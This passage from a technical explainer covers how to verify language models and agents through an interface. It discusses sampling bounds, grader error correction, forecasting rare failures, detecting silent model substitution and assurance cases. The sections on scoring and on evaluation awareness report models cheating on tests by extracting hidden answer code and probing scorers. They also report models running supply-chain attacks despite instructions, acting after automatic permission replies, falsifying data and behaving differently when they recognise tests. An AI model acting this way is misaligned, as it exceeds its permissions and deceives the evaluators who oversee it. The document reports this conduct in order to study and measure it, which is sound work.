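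## Verifying language models and agents through an interface

Suppose the carmaker also wants a chat assistant in its cars, built on a language model that another company runs. The assistant can answer drivers' questions about warning lights, search the manual and book repairs. One requirement is that it never tells a driver to keep going when the brake warning light is on. The carmaker can still only send inputs and read outputs, but both are much harder to define than photographs and labels.

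### What changes with a language model

Drivers can phrase a question in endless ways, and no measure like R4's pixel distance separates a harmless rewording from a new question. The model's answers can vary just as widely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible outputs as |V|ᴸ, where |V| is the number of tokens the model can choose from and L is the length of the answer in tokens. If the model chooses from 100,000 tokens and the answer is 100 tokens long, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs.

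The service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get good advice on one run and bad advice on another. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure rather than a fixed pass or fail result. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Changing it can change the probability of failure, so the claim has to include the temperature.

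A driver's second message depends on the assistant's first answer, so the verifier has to simulate the driver too and sample whole conversations. Some testing tools rewind a conversation and try a different message from the same point, but the resulting conversations are not independent because they share a beginning.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can also fail through its actions, such as deleting a file. Testing it requires an environment for it to act in, and each run can be long and expensive. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test hacking skills. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and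 cost $168. At that price, the 2,995 clean runs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $500,000.

Agent tests therefore tend to be small. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. Its lower bound is 76% if that run is excluded and 66% if it is counted as a failure. A dozen runs can be enough to show that a model often does something, but are too few to show that it rarely does.

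The test conditions also limit what can be concluded from the result. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled and no security staff defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

### A rate claim over prompts and repeated answers

A rate claim about a language model needs a prompt generator, which is a procedure for drawing test prompts at random. The carmaker's generator might pick a real question from a driver, then a car model and a warning light. For a prompt x, let p(x) be the probability of an unacceptable answer. The carmaker can then make either of these claims:

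- The average of p(x) over the generator's prompts is at most r.
- At most a fraction r of the prompts have p(x) above a level τ.

The first claim limits the overall rate of bad answers drivers receive, and the second limits how many questions are especially risky. An assistant that always gives bad advice on one question in 200, and never on the others, has an average rate of bad advice of 0.5%.

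To test the first claim, the verifier draws n fresh prompts and reads one answer to each. The binomial rule for independent samples applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on whether the randomness comes from the prompts or the answers.

For the second claim, the verifier can read k answers to each of n prompts and accept only if all of them are clean. If more than a fraction r of the prompts had p(x) above τ, a random prompt would give k clean answers with probability below

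1 − r(1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ).

The verifier chooses n so that this number raised to the power n is at most δ. With r and τ both at 1% and 95% confidence, reading 299 answers per prompt takes 314 prompts, or about 94,000 queries. Reading one answer per prompt takes 29,956 prompts but only 29,956 queries. Reading many answers per prompt is therefore worthwhile only when prompts are expensive, for instance when experts write each one.

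*Lumos* (2025) makes a similar claim, for example that an answer is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. The method draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable answers and calculates an exact binomial interval for the true probability. If every answer is safe, 299 prompts are enough to support the example claim with 95% confidence.

*BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts and calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of an unacceptable answer to each one, instead of sampling answers. A verifier can get such bounds by following the model's possible continuations and adding up their probabilities. If the unacceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 3%, the acceptable ones 95% and the unexplored ones 2%, the risk for that prompt is between 3% and 5%. The calculation needs token probabilities, so it requires grey-box access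 unless the ordinary interface returns them.

BEAVER's test prompts combined a basic request with a hostile system prompt, drawn from a bank of personas and instructions meant to defeat the model's safety training. On a privacy task with 300 prompts, at least 42% of these hostile contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence level to 99% lowered the bounds by only one or two percentage points. All five models therefore handle this kind of attack badly, but the bounds don't measure how often an ordinary customer would see a privacy failure, because ordinary customers don't write such prompts.

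To accept a model, the carmaker needs an upper bound on its violation rate. Lower bounds like BEAVER's can only show that a model is unsafe. Even that is difficult for a well-trained model, because harmful answers are so rare that plain sampling typically finds none and gives a lower bound of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* steers the model towards harmful outputs as it generates them, while still giving a rigorous lower bound on how often they occur without steering. This bound can disprove a claim that harmful answers never happen, or happen less than once in some very large number of queries.

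### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Evaluators usually have another language model decide whether each answer breaks the rule about brake lights, because there are thousands of answers to read. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that people commonly report such a model's verdicts without correcting them or giving a confidence interval.

Let θ be the true violation rate, s the share of violations that the grader catches, and a the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The share of answers it flags is

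f = sθ + a(1 − θ), which gives θ = (f − a) / (s − a).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction, which dates from 1978, and adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling work that makes the interval narrower.

Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of the assistant's answers, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of clean answers. The true violation rate is then (0.005 − 0.004) / (0.8 − 0.004), or about 0.13%. Roughly four out of five flags are false alarms, and the uncorrected 0.5% is about four times the true rate.

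A small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the carmaker estimated that rate from 1,000 clean answers, four of which the grader flagged, its 95% interval would run from 0.11% to 1.02%. At the lower end, the true violation rate would be about 0.49%. At any false-alarm rate of 0.5% or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number. The data are therefore consistent with any violation rate from zero to nearly four times the estimate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 61,000 human-checked clean answers.

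People can read the flagged answers instead, which takes much less work. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader flags about 50, and about 10 of those will be real violations. Dividing 10 by 10,000, and then by 0.8 to allow for the violations the grader missed, gives an estimated violation rate of 0.125%. The false-alarm rate no longer enters the calculation, and the 95% interval narrows to between 0.06% and 0.23% if the grader catches exactly 80% of violations.

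The 80% is harder to check because measuring it requires a collection of known violations, and a good assistant produces very few. The carmaker could write some or provoke them with hostile prompts, but the grader may catch these more easily than the subtle mistakes the assistant makes on its own. Reading a random 1,000 unflagged answers doesn't help much either, because even if none contained a violation, the rate of missed violations could still be as high as 0.3%.

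The correction is useless when the grader is barely better than chance, because it divides any error in the flagged share, f, by s − a. This difference is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J. An error of one percentage point in f becomes an error of 1.25 points in θ when J is 0.8, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines the effect of saving money by measuring a grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. If the supplier updates the assistant and its new violations are better disguised, the grader might catch only 40% of them. The same flagged share of 0.5% would then mean a true violation rate of about 0.25%, twice as high as before, and evaluators could not detect the change from the flagged share.

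Guarantees for the grader have the same limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves bounds on a grader's error for one fixed combination of model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. If any of these changes, the verifier needs a labelled sample from the new combination. A developer who tries several instructions for the grader and keeps the one that does best on the test sample has to account for that choice in the bound, because the same sample is used both to choose the instruction and to estimate the grader's error.

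### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to find

A car assistant might be tested on only a thousand questions and then answer a million a month. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions would probably not appear in the test, but it would occur about ten times a month on the road.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks by measuring p(x), the "elicitation probability", for each test prompt and extrapolating from how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. A prompt that gives no bad answer in one try may still have a p(x) of 1%, which a simple count of failures would miss.

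The extrapolation has three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if one prompt in 100 reaches a p(x) of 0.001 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.01, then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 1.33 and then 0.89, which gives a forecast failure rate of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

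Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Anthropic's models of 2024. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

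For most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers read directly from the token probabilities. The carmaker would have to estimate p(x) by asking each question many times. Jones and colleagues also tried this, using 10,000 prompts and at least 100 answers to each from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any prompt would fail more than half the time. But asking 1,000 questions 100 times each takes 100,000 queries, and 100 answers to a question seldom distinguish a p(x) of 0.001 from zero.

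The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. That would no longer hold if drivers discovered that the assistant gives in after several complaints and told each other. The forecast also assumes that the riskiest prompts continue the trend of the ten highest seen so far, which a prompt containing a backdoor's secret trigger would not do. The forecast has no confidence level, so it cannot establish a rate claim. The carmaker can still use it to see that an assistant with a clean test record is likely to fail within its first month, which is a good reason to fix the assistant before release.

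### Using the internals to estimate low probabilities

A verifier with access to the activations can estimate p(x) even for prompts where a million answers might not include a failure. Jones and colleagues say the closest earlier work to their own is a 2024 paper in which Wu and Hilton forecast how often a model would produce one specific token on prompts from an artificial distribution. Jones and colleagues covered a wider range of behaviours, including whole answers, but they often tested whether an answer was harmful just by checking for a keyword.

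*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to trained language models. Its method, GA-AMLS, is related to Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare failure in steps by making many small changes to an input. A small change to a photograph is easy to define, but replacing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning, so GA-AMLS changes the activations instead.

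The paper presents the two approaches as complementary. GA-AMLS could supply accurate values of p(x), and the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues could then predict the worst value over many more prompts. The result would still be an estimate. Another group's methods provide mathematical guarantees, but they apply to small networks with random weights and to simple input distributions. The carmaker could not use any of these methods by itself, but it could ask the supplier to run one and report the result.

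### When the scoring rule decides the result

Agents can also pass a test by cheating, and the scorer then has to decide how to count those passes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

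GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
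| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules, but underestimates its skill if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at exploiting the test. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

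METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The problem affects more than one model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's results for five models on hacking tasks with clear rules. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. The rates for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) fall inside that interval, and the results do not clearly show which of these three OpenAI models cheats most. AISI found that the models often tried several methods, such as searching the internet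 for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the scoring software.

The carmaker can avoid disputes over its results by writing the scoring rule into the property before testing. For example, the rule should define whether it counts as a failed booking, a separate violation or both if the assistant reports that it booked a repair but has only edited the log that the grader reads.

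### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

In September 2026, AISI reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside its simulated hacking tests. In these tests, the set task was hard and the internet seemed to be available by accident. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a completed attack of this kind, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the 29.2% describes the model, not the service customers use.

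The article doesn't give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate an interval for a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts for AISI's evaluation. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, the model behaved maliciously in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, 95% interval 9.3% to 15.2%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%, 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%). The 12.0% and the 29.2% must come from different runs or different definitions of the behaviour, so the interval for one does not apply to the other.

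Clearer instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, which shows how strongly a rate depends on the prompt generator. The intervals cover only chance variation between runs of the same test. They also assume that the runs are independent. If the 499 runs were many repeats of a few scenarios, the uncertainty about new scenarios would be much larger.

The model often asked for permission before acting and got an automatic reply. According to the system card, it sometimes went ahead anyway, even when its reasoning identified the reply as automatic. An evaluator therefore has to choose the simulated user's replies as carefully as the first prompt.

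### Models that can tell they are being tested

Every bound on a violation rate assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Evaluation awareness can make this assumption false even if the test prompts match real ones in subject and wording. The carmaker might get 2,995 answers without a violation from a model that gives good advice only when it recognises a test.

If a model recognised only some tests, and did so at random, the effect on the results would be limited. Suppose it recognises half of all tests, regardless of their content, and behaves perfectly in those. Its violation rate in use would then be twice the rate in testing, and the carmaker could halve its threshold to compensate. But a model is likely to recognise some tests more easily than others, perhaps including those that offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave. If it recognises every test in which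 it would otherwise commit a violation, testing will find no violations, however large the sample.

AISI's 12.0% figure could also overstate the danger in real systems. Other language models simulated all of the tools, and GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, sometimes pointing out real inaccuracies. It may have attacked outside targets only because it had correctly worked out that they were fake. AISI had not settled this when OpenAI published the system card, and noted that models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

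The highest recent rates of evaluation awareness in the system card come from Apollo Research, which searched GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs of it. It found them in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is narrow, from 0.10% to 0.27%, but Apollo Research considers low rates like this weak evidence about the model's behaviour because of the model's evaluation awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

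Counts based on written reasoning are probably too low, as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview's reasoning with its activations suggested. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model, GPT-6 Astra, continue from there with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, far below Apollo Research's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations. Another model, asked to pick the real conversation from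 a pair, chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI then repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the comparison between the two models more credible, but it cannot correct for awareness that was absent from their written reasoning. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers' tasks.

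A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller in realistic settings than in artificial ones. In one artificial test, Sol attacked a planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, while serious flags in the simulated coding work only halved. The post attributes this difference to training that fixes particular failures without fixing their cause. That is possible, but OpenAI states that it did not train the model specifically for the planted-target test. The post also overstates its case by calling minor flags almost equally common in the two models, when they fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

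*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures, among other things, a model's willingness to sabotage safety research and its ability to distinguish tests from real use. Measuring both lets an evaluator judge how far to trust a low rate of sabotage. Because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had caught and reported the problems. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to hide them.

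The carmaker can apply the same remedy on a smaller scale. With drivers' permission, it can replay real conversations up to the question about the brake light, using the cars' system prompt and tools. It can also run each test in two versions, one realistic and one obviously artificial. If the assistant gives worse advice in the realistic version, the carmaker should discard the passing results from the artificial one. Equal results would not prove that the assistant mistook the realistic version for a real conversation.

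## Checking the deployed version and judging the result

Every result so far applies to the version of the model that the verifier queried. R5 requires customers' cars to get that same version.

### How a model can change behind an interface

A supplier can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely. A busy supplier may also send some requests to a less heavily used variant, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Other changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

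Unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", may also substitute another model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. They audited three by requesting eight models from each and identifying the model behind the answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 cases.

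Correctly identifying the model is not enough to meet R5, either. The method recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The carmaker therefore has to confirm the model's name and also check that the service's behaviour is unchanged.

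### Fingerprint queries for the sign reader

A hash, a short code calculated from a file, would identify the model's weights exactly, but a dishonest supplier can publish the hash of one file and run another. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) instead uses images that the model only just assigns to one label or another. It compresses an ordinary image into a short list of numbers, alters the numbers until the image rebuilt from them gets a different label, and keeps images from either side of that point. Even a slight change to the model tends to change some of these labels. The verifier saves the labels during the original test and sends the same images again later. If a deterministic service returns a different label for any of them, it has changed.

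This method needs only labels, so the carmaker can use it. Wang and colleagues tried it on image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor, and on classifiers with 15% to 24% of their weights removed. One query exposed a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier 76% of the time, and five queries exposed every altered classifier they tested.

Five queries are too few if the supplier sends only some requests to the altered model. Suppose one request in ten goes to the altered model, which gives a different label for 76% of fingerprint images. Each query then has a 7.6% chance of exposing the change, and five queries together have about a 33% chance. Reaching 95% takes 38 queries, because (1 − 0.076)³⁸ is just under 0.05.

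The supplier could also recognise the fingerprint images and answer them with the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore select images that look natural and use each only once. The carmaker should also send the images from ordinary cars' accounts, mixed with real photographs.

### Statistical comparisons for the chat assistant

A language model can answer the same prompt differently without having changed, so the verifier has to compare patterns of answers. B3IT, the tool from Chauvin and colleagues, looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero the model should always output the more probable token, but tiny rounding differences make the output vary on these prompts. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time.

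B3IT sends each of five such prompts three times. One prompt would not be enough, because when two tokens are equally likely, its three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts in only one of 1,024 checks on average.

In a trial, B3IT detected lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services within 23 days. One supplier's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, but nobody knows how many of the others were real model changes. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. The method needs a suitable prompt, and Chauvin and colleagues found none for 22% of the 131 services they searched.

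Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for models with public weights. The verifier runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be coming from that model. Honest suppliers differ in temperature and other settings, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the count with a limit set from honest configurations.

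On 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Mei and colleagues then mixed in answers from other models to simulate substitution. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. They also adapted two earlier tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), but neither adaptation detected any substitution in the settings where they compared the methods.

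The new test failed badly on one plausible substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's platform. With long answers, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the 400 answers. A supplier who quietly went back to an earlier version could therefore pass. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt. That would be a false alarm for a customer who only cares whether the service runs the advertised weights, but the carmaker would want to know about the change.

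*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a tool for customers who suspect partial substitution. It estimates the share of requests going to another model and names the likely substitute.

Quantised copies are particularly hard to recognise from the text they produce. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four language models from those of their quantised copies, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Token probabilities provide stronger evidence, but only if the supplier returns them and the verifier has a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

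### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hardware can provide better evidence for R5 if the supplier cooperates. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. If the carmaker records the hash of the weights during verification, it can compare that hash with later signed statements. It then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the supplier. The statement should also cover the software that prepares photographs, because changes to that software can alter the labels.

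Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed a language model with 8 billion parameters running on one Nvidia H100 processor. Protection reduced total output by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The delay before the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative that lets a supplier prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Cai and colleagues describe the computation required as substantial for large language models, though it may be more manageable for a small sign classifier. Both methods show only that the model is the one the carmaker tested, not that it is safe.

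### Which changes require another test

The carmaker should repeat its tests after any change that could alter an answer, such as new weights, quantisation, a new filter or different image-resizing software. For the chat assistant, these changes include a new system prompt or temperature. A new camera or a launch in another country also requires a new R3 sample, because the photographs will come from a different distribution. R4 requires a new search when someone publishes a stronger attack, even if the service is unchanged.

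Some of the old evidence for R3 can remain useful after an update. If the new version misreads a photograph, either the old version misread it too or the two versions disagree. The new error rate is therefore at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

Suppose the old version read 7,376 random photographs without an error. This bounds its error rate at 1 in 2,000 with 97.5% confidence. If the carmaker also saved the old version's answers to another 7,376 random photographs, it can send those photographs to the new version and compare the answers. If the answers all match, the disagreement rate is at most 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence, and together the two results establish R3 with 95% confidence. Nobody has to label the second set. This works if the supplier is honest, but a dishonest one could recognise the photographs and repeat the old answers.

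R1 and R2 do not carry over in this way, because each is a universal claim that one changed answer can make false. The verifier has to repeat both tests in full and get a new Lipschitz constant for R2.

### A completed report for R1 to R5

A verification report should let someone else judge the result and repeat the test. For each requirement, it should state the claim, the model version, the tester's level of access, the source of the inputs and the number of queries. It should also state the violations found, the grader's error rate, the assumptions, and the date or event after which the result is no longer valid.

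The table gives invented results for one version of the sign-reading service, which the carmaker calls version 7. The carmaker has strengthened R1 and R2 to require the correct label.

| | R1: brightness | R2: rotation | R3: error rate | R4: attacker | R5: same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | Correct at all 101 brightness settings for every photograph tested | Correct at every angle up to 10 degrees for every photograph tested | At most 1 sign in 1,000 misread, with 95% confidence | This search found no violation | Daily checks found no change |
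| Access | Labels | Scores and a Lipschitz constant from the supplier | Labels | Labels | Labels |
| Inputs | 3,300 random photographs | Same 3,300 | Same 3,300 | 100 of the 3,300 | 38 unused fingerprint images a day for 30 days |
| Queries | 333,300 | 135,300 | 3,300, already counted under R1 | 100,000 | 1,140 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader error | Reviewers caught all 400 planted errors | As for R1 | As for R1 | Search found 59 of 59 wide planted faults but 11 of 59 narrow ones | None, as a program compares the labels |
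| Main assumption | The service always gives the same answer to the same photograph | The constant is correct | The photographs represent the roads | Attackers search no better than the verifier | The supplier cannot recognise the images |
| Valid until | Next version | Next version | Next version, camera or country | Next version or stronger attack | Next daily check |
| Decision | Accept for the photographs tested | Accept for the photographs tested, if the constant is correct | Accept | Do not accept | Accept while the checks continue |

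The sample is larger than the 2,995 photographs in the simple calculation because reviewers can miss a misreading. If reviewers catch all 400 planted errors, this shows with 99% confidence that they catch at least 98.8% of errors like those. At that catch rate, finding no errors in about 3,260 photographs establishes R3's limit with 96% confidence. The two error probabilities, 1% and 4%, add up to the 5% that R3 allows.

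The carmaker can therefore accept the service on safety grounds for the tested conditions, provided that the rest of the car catches enough of the remaining errors. It should not accept R4, because the search missed most of the narrow planted faults, so its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none exists. The supplier might also be the attacker, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

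The carmaker could still use the service if it removes the opportunity for the attack. A connection that detects tampering would stop anyone from altering photographs between the camera and the service, but it would not protect against a malicious supplier or a sticker on the sign.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about a system. For the car, the top claim might be that misread signs cause at most 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour. Supporting claims would cover how often the service misreads a sign, how often later checks catch the error, and whether the car still uses the tested version. Each supporting claim needs evidence and a list of its assumptions.

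Laying out the argument this way exposes a gap in the report. R3 fits the harm budget only if the later checks let through at most one misreading in 600,000, but the table contains no evidence about those checks. The carmaker cannot make the top claim until it has tested the checks on the kinds of sign the service misreads.

The structure also helps prevent double counting. For example, R1's extra queries do not tighten R3's bound. The carmaker cannot multiply two 5% error probabilities and claim 99.75% confidence, because one unlucky sample could make both tests wrong. If it had planned two independent samples of 3,300 photographs and found no errors in either, it could combine them and roughly halve the bound on the error rate.

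When the top claim needs several separate claims to be true, their error probabilities add up. If R3 and a claim about the later checks each have 95% confidence, the carmaker can say only that both hold with at least 90% confidence. R4's failed search has no such probability, so it adds nothing to that figure. A version change would undermine all of R1 to R4, so R5 belongs near the top of the argument, where a reader can see how much depends on it.

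### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's enforcement powers over their developers began in August 2026. The Commission can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers could apply to the model behind the chat assistant, but not to a classifier that only reads signs.

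The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems. Levy and Perl note that it requires evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without specifying what form the evidence should take. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Illinois's audits begin in 2028. An audit can examine a developer's procedures, its test records or the model itself, but good procedures alone would not establish a claim such as R3.

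According to AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, evaluating "substantially novel systems" often takes at least 20 business days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the same period is appropriate for most systemic risks. miclchen's list of testing periods suggests that many evaluators get less time, though miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR had access to GPT-5 from four weeks before its release. Evaluators also often test an earlier version than the one released, which raises the same problem as R5.

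The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 explains how to use formal methods. Part 2 is of limited use to a carmaker without the weights, but it could help the supplier produce evidence such as the Lipschitz constant for R2.

### Regulation by statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then tests the system with RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate failure rates from the model's scores. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. Anyone with suitable access can repeat the test, and the developer must repeat it after a material update or a change in the system's use.

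Separating the two stages is a good idea, because no measurement can determine how many failures society should accept. Levy and Perl don't specify how the authority should decide this. They want regulators and developers to define the range of inputs together, which gives developers influence over the result.

That influence can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a service misreads 1 sign in 100 in snow and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. If snow accounts for 2% of the test distribution, the overall error rate is about 0.03% and the service meets R3. At 10% snow, the rate is about 0.11% and it fails. A regulator therefore needs its own evidence about road conditions, unless it sets a separate limit for each kind of weather.

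The proposal's example, an automatic braking system, shows further problems with the second stage. Levy and Perl set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour but compare it with a failure probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each failed image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The sample size is also unrealistic. Levy and Perl suggest calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence. An exact binomial test with no failures would need 4.6 billion, still far too many to label by hand. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for a real braking system and accept that full validation would require one.

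Another flaw is that the test starts only from images the system already classifies correctly. A braking system could miss one pedestrian in ten under normal conditions and still pass, because the test would leave those pedestrians out. If the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl also allow the developer to narrow the range of inputs until they do. The certificate would then cover only that narrower range, which may leave out the conditions that matter on the road. Since RoMA excludes deliberate attacks, it also cannot provide the cybersecurity evidence the AI Act requires.

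A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with a binomial test on random inputs, including those the system gets wrong from the start. This would work for limits around R3's 1 in 1,000, but much stricter limits would need evidence about the whole system. The European rule on speed assistance already has a public threshold, though the manufacturer helps choose the test route.

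## Why verification researchers and security practitioners struggle to work together
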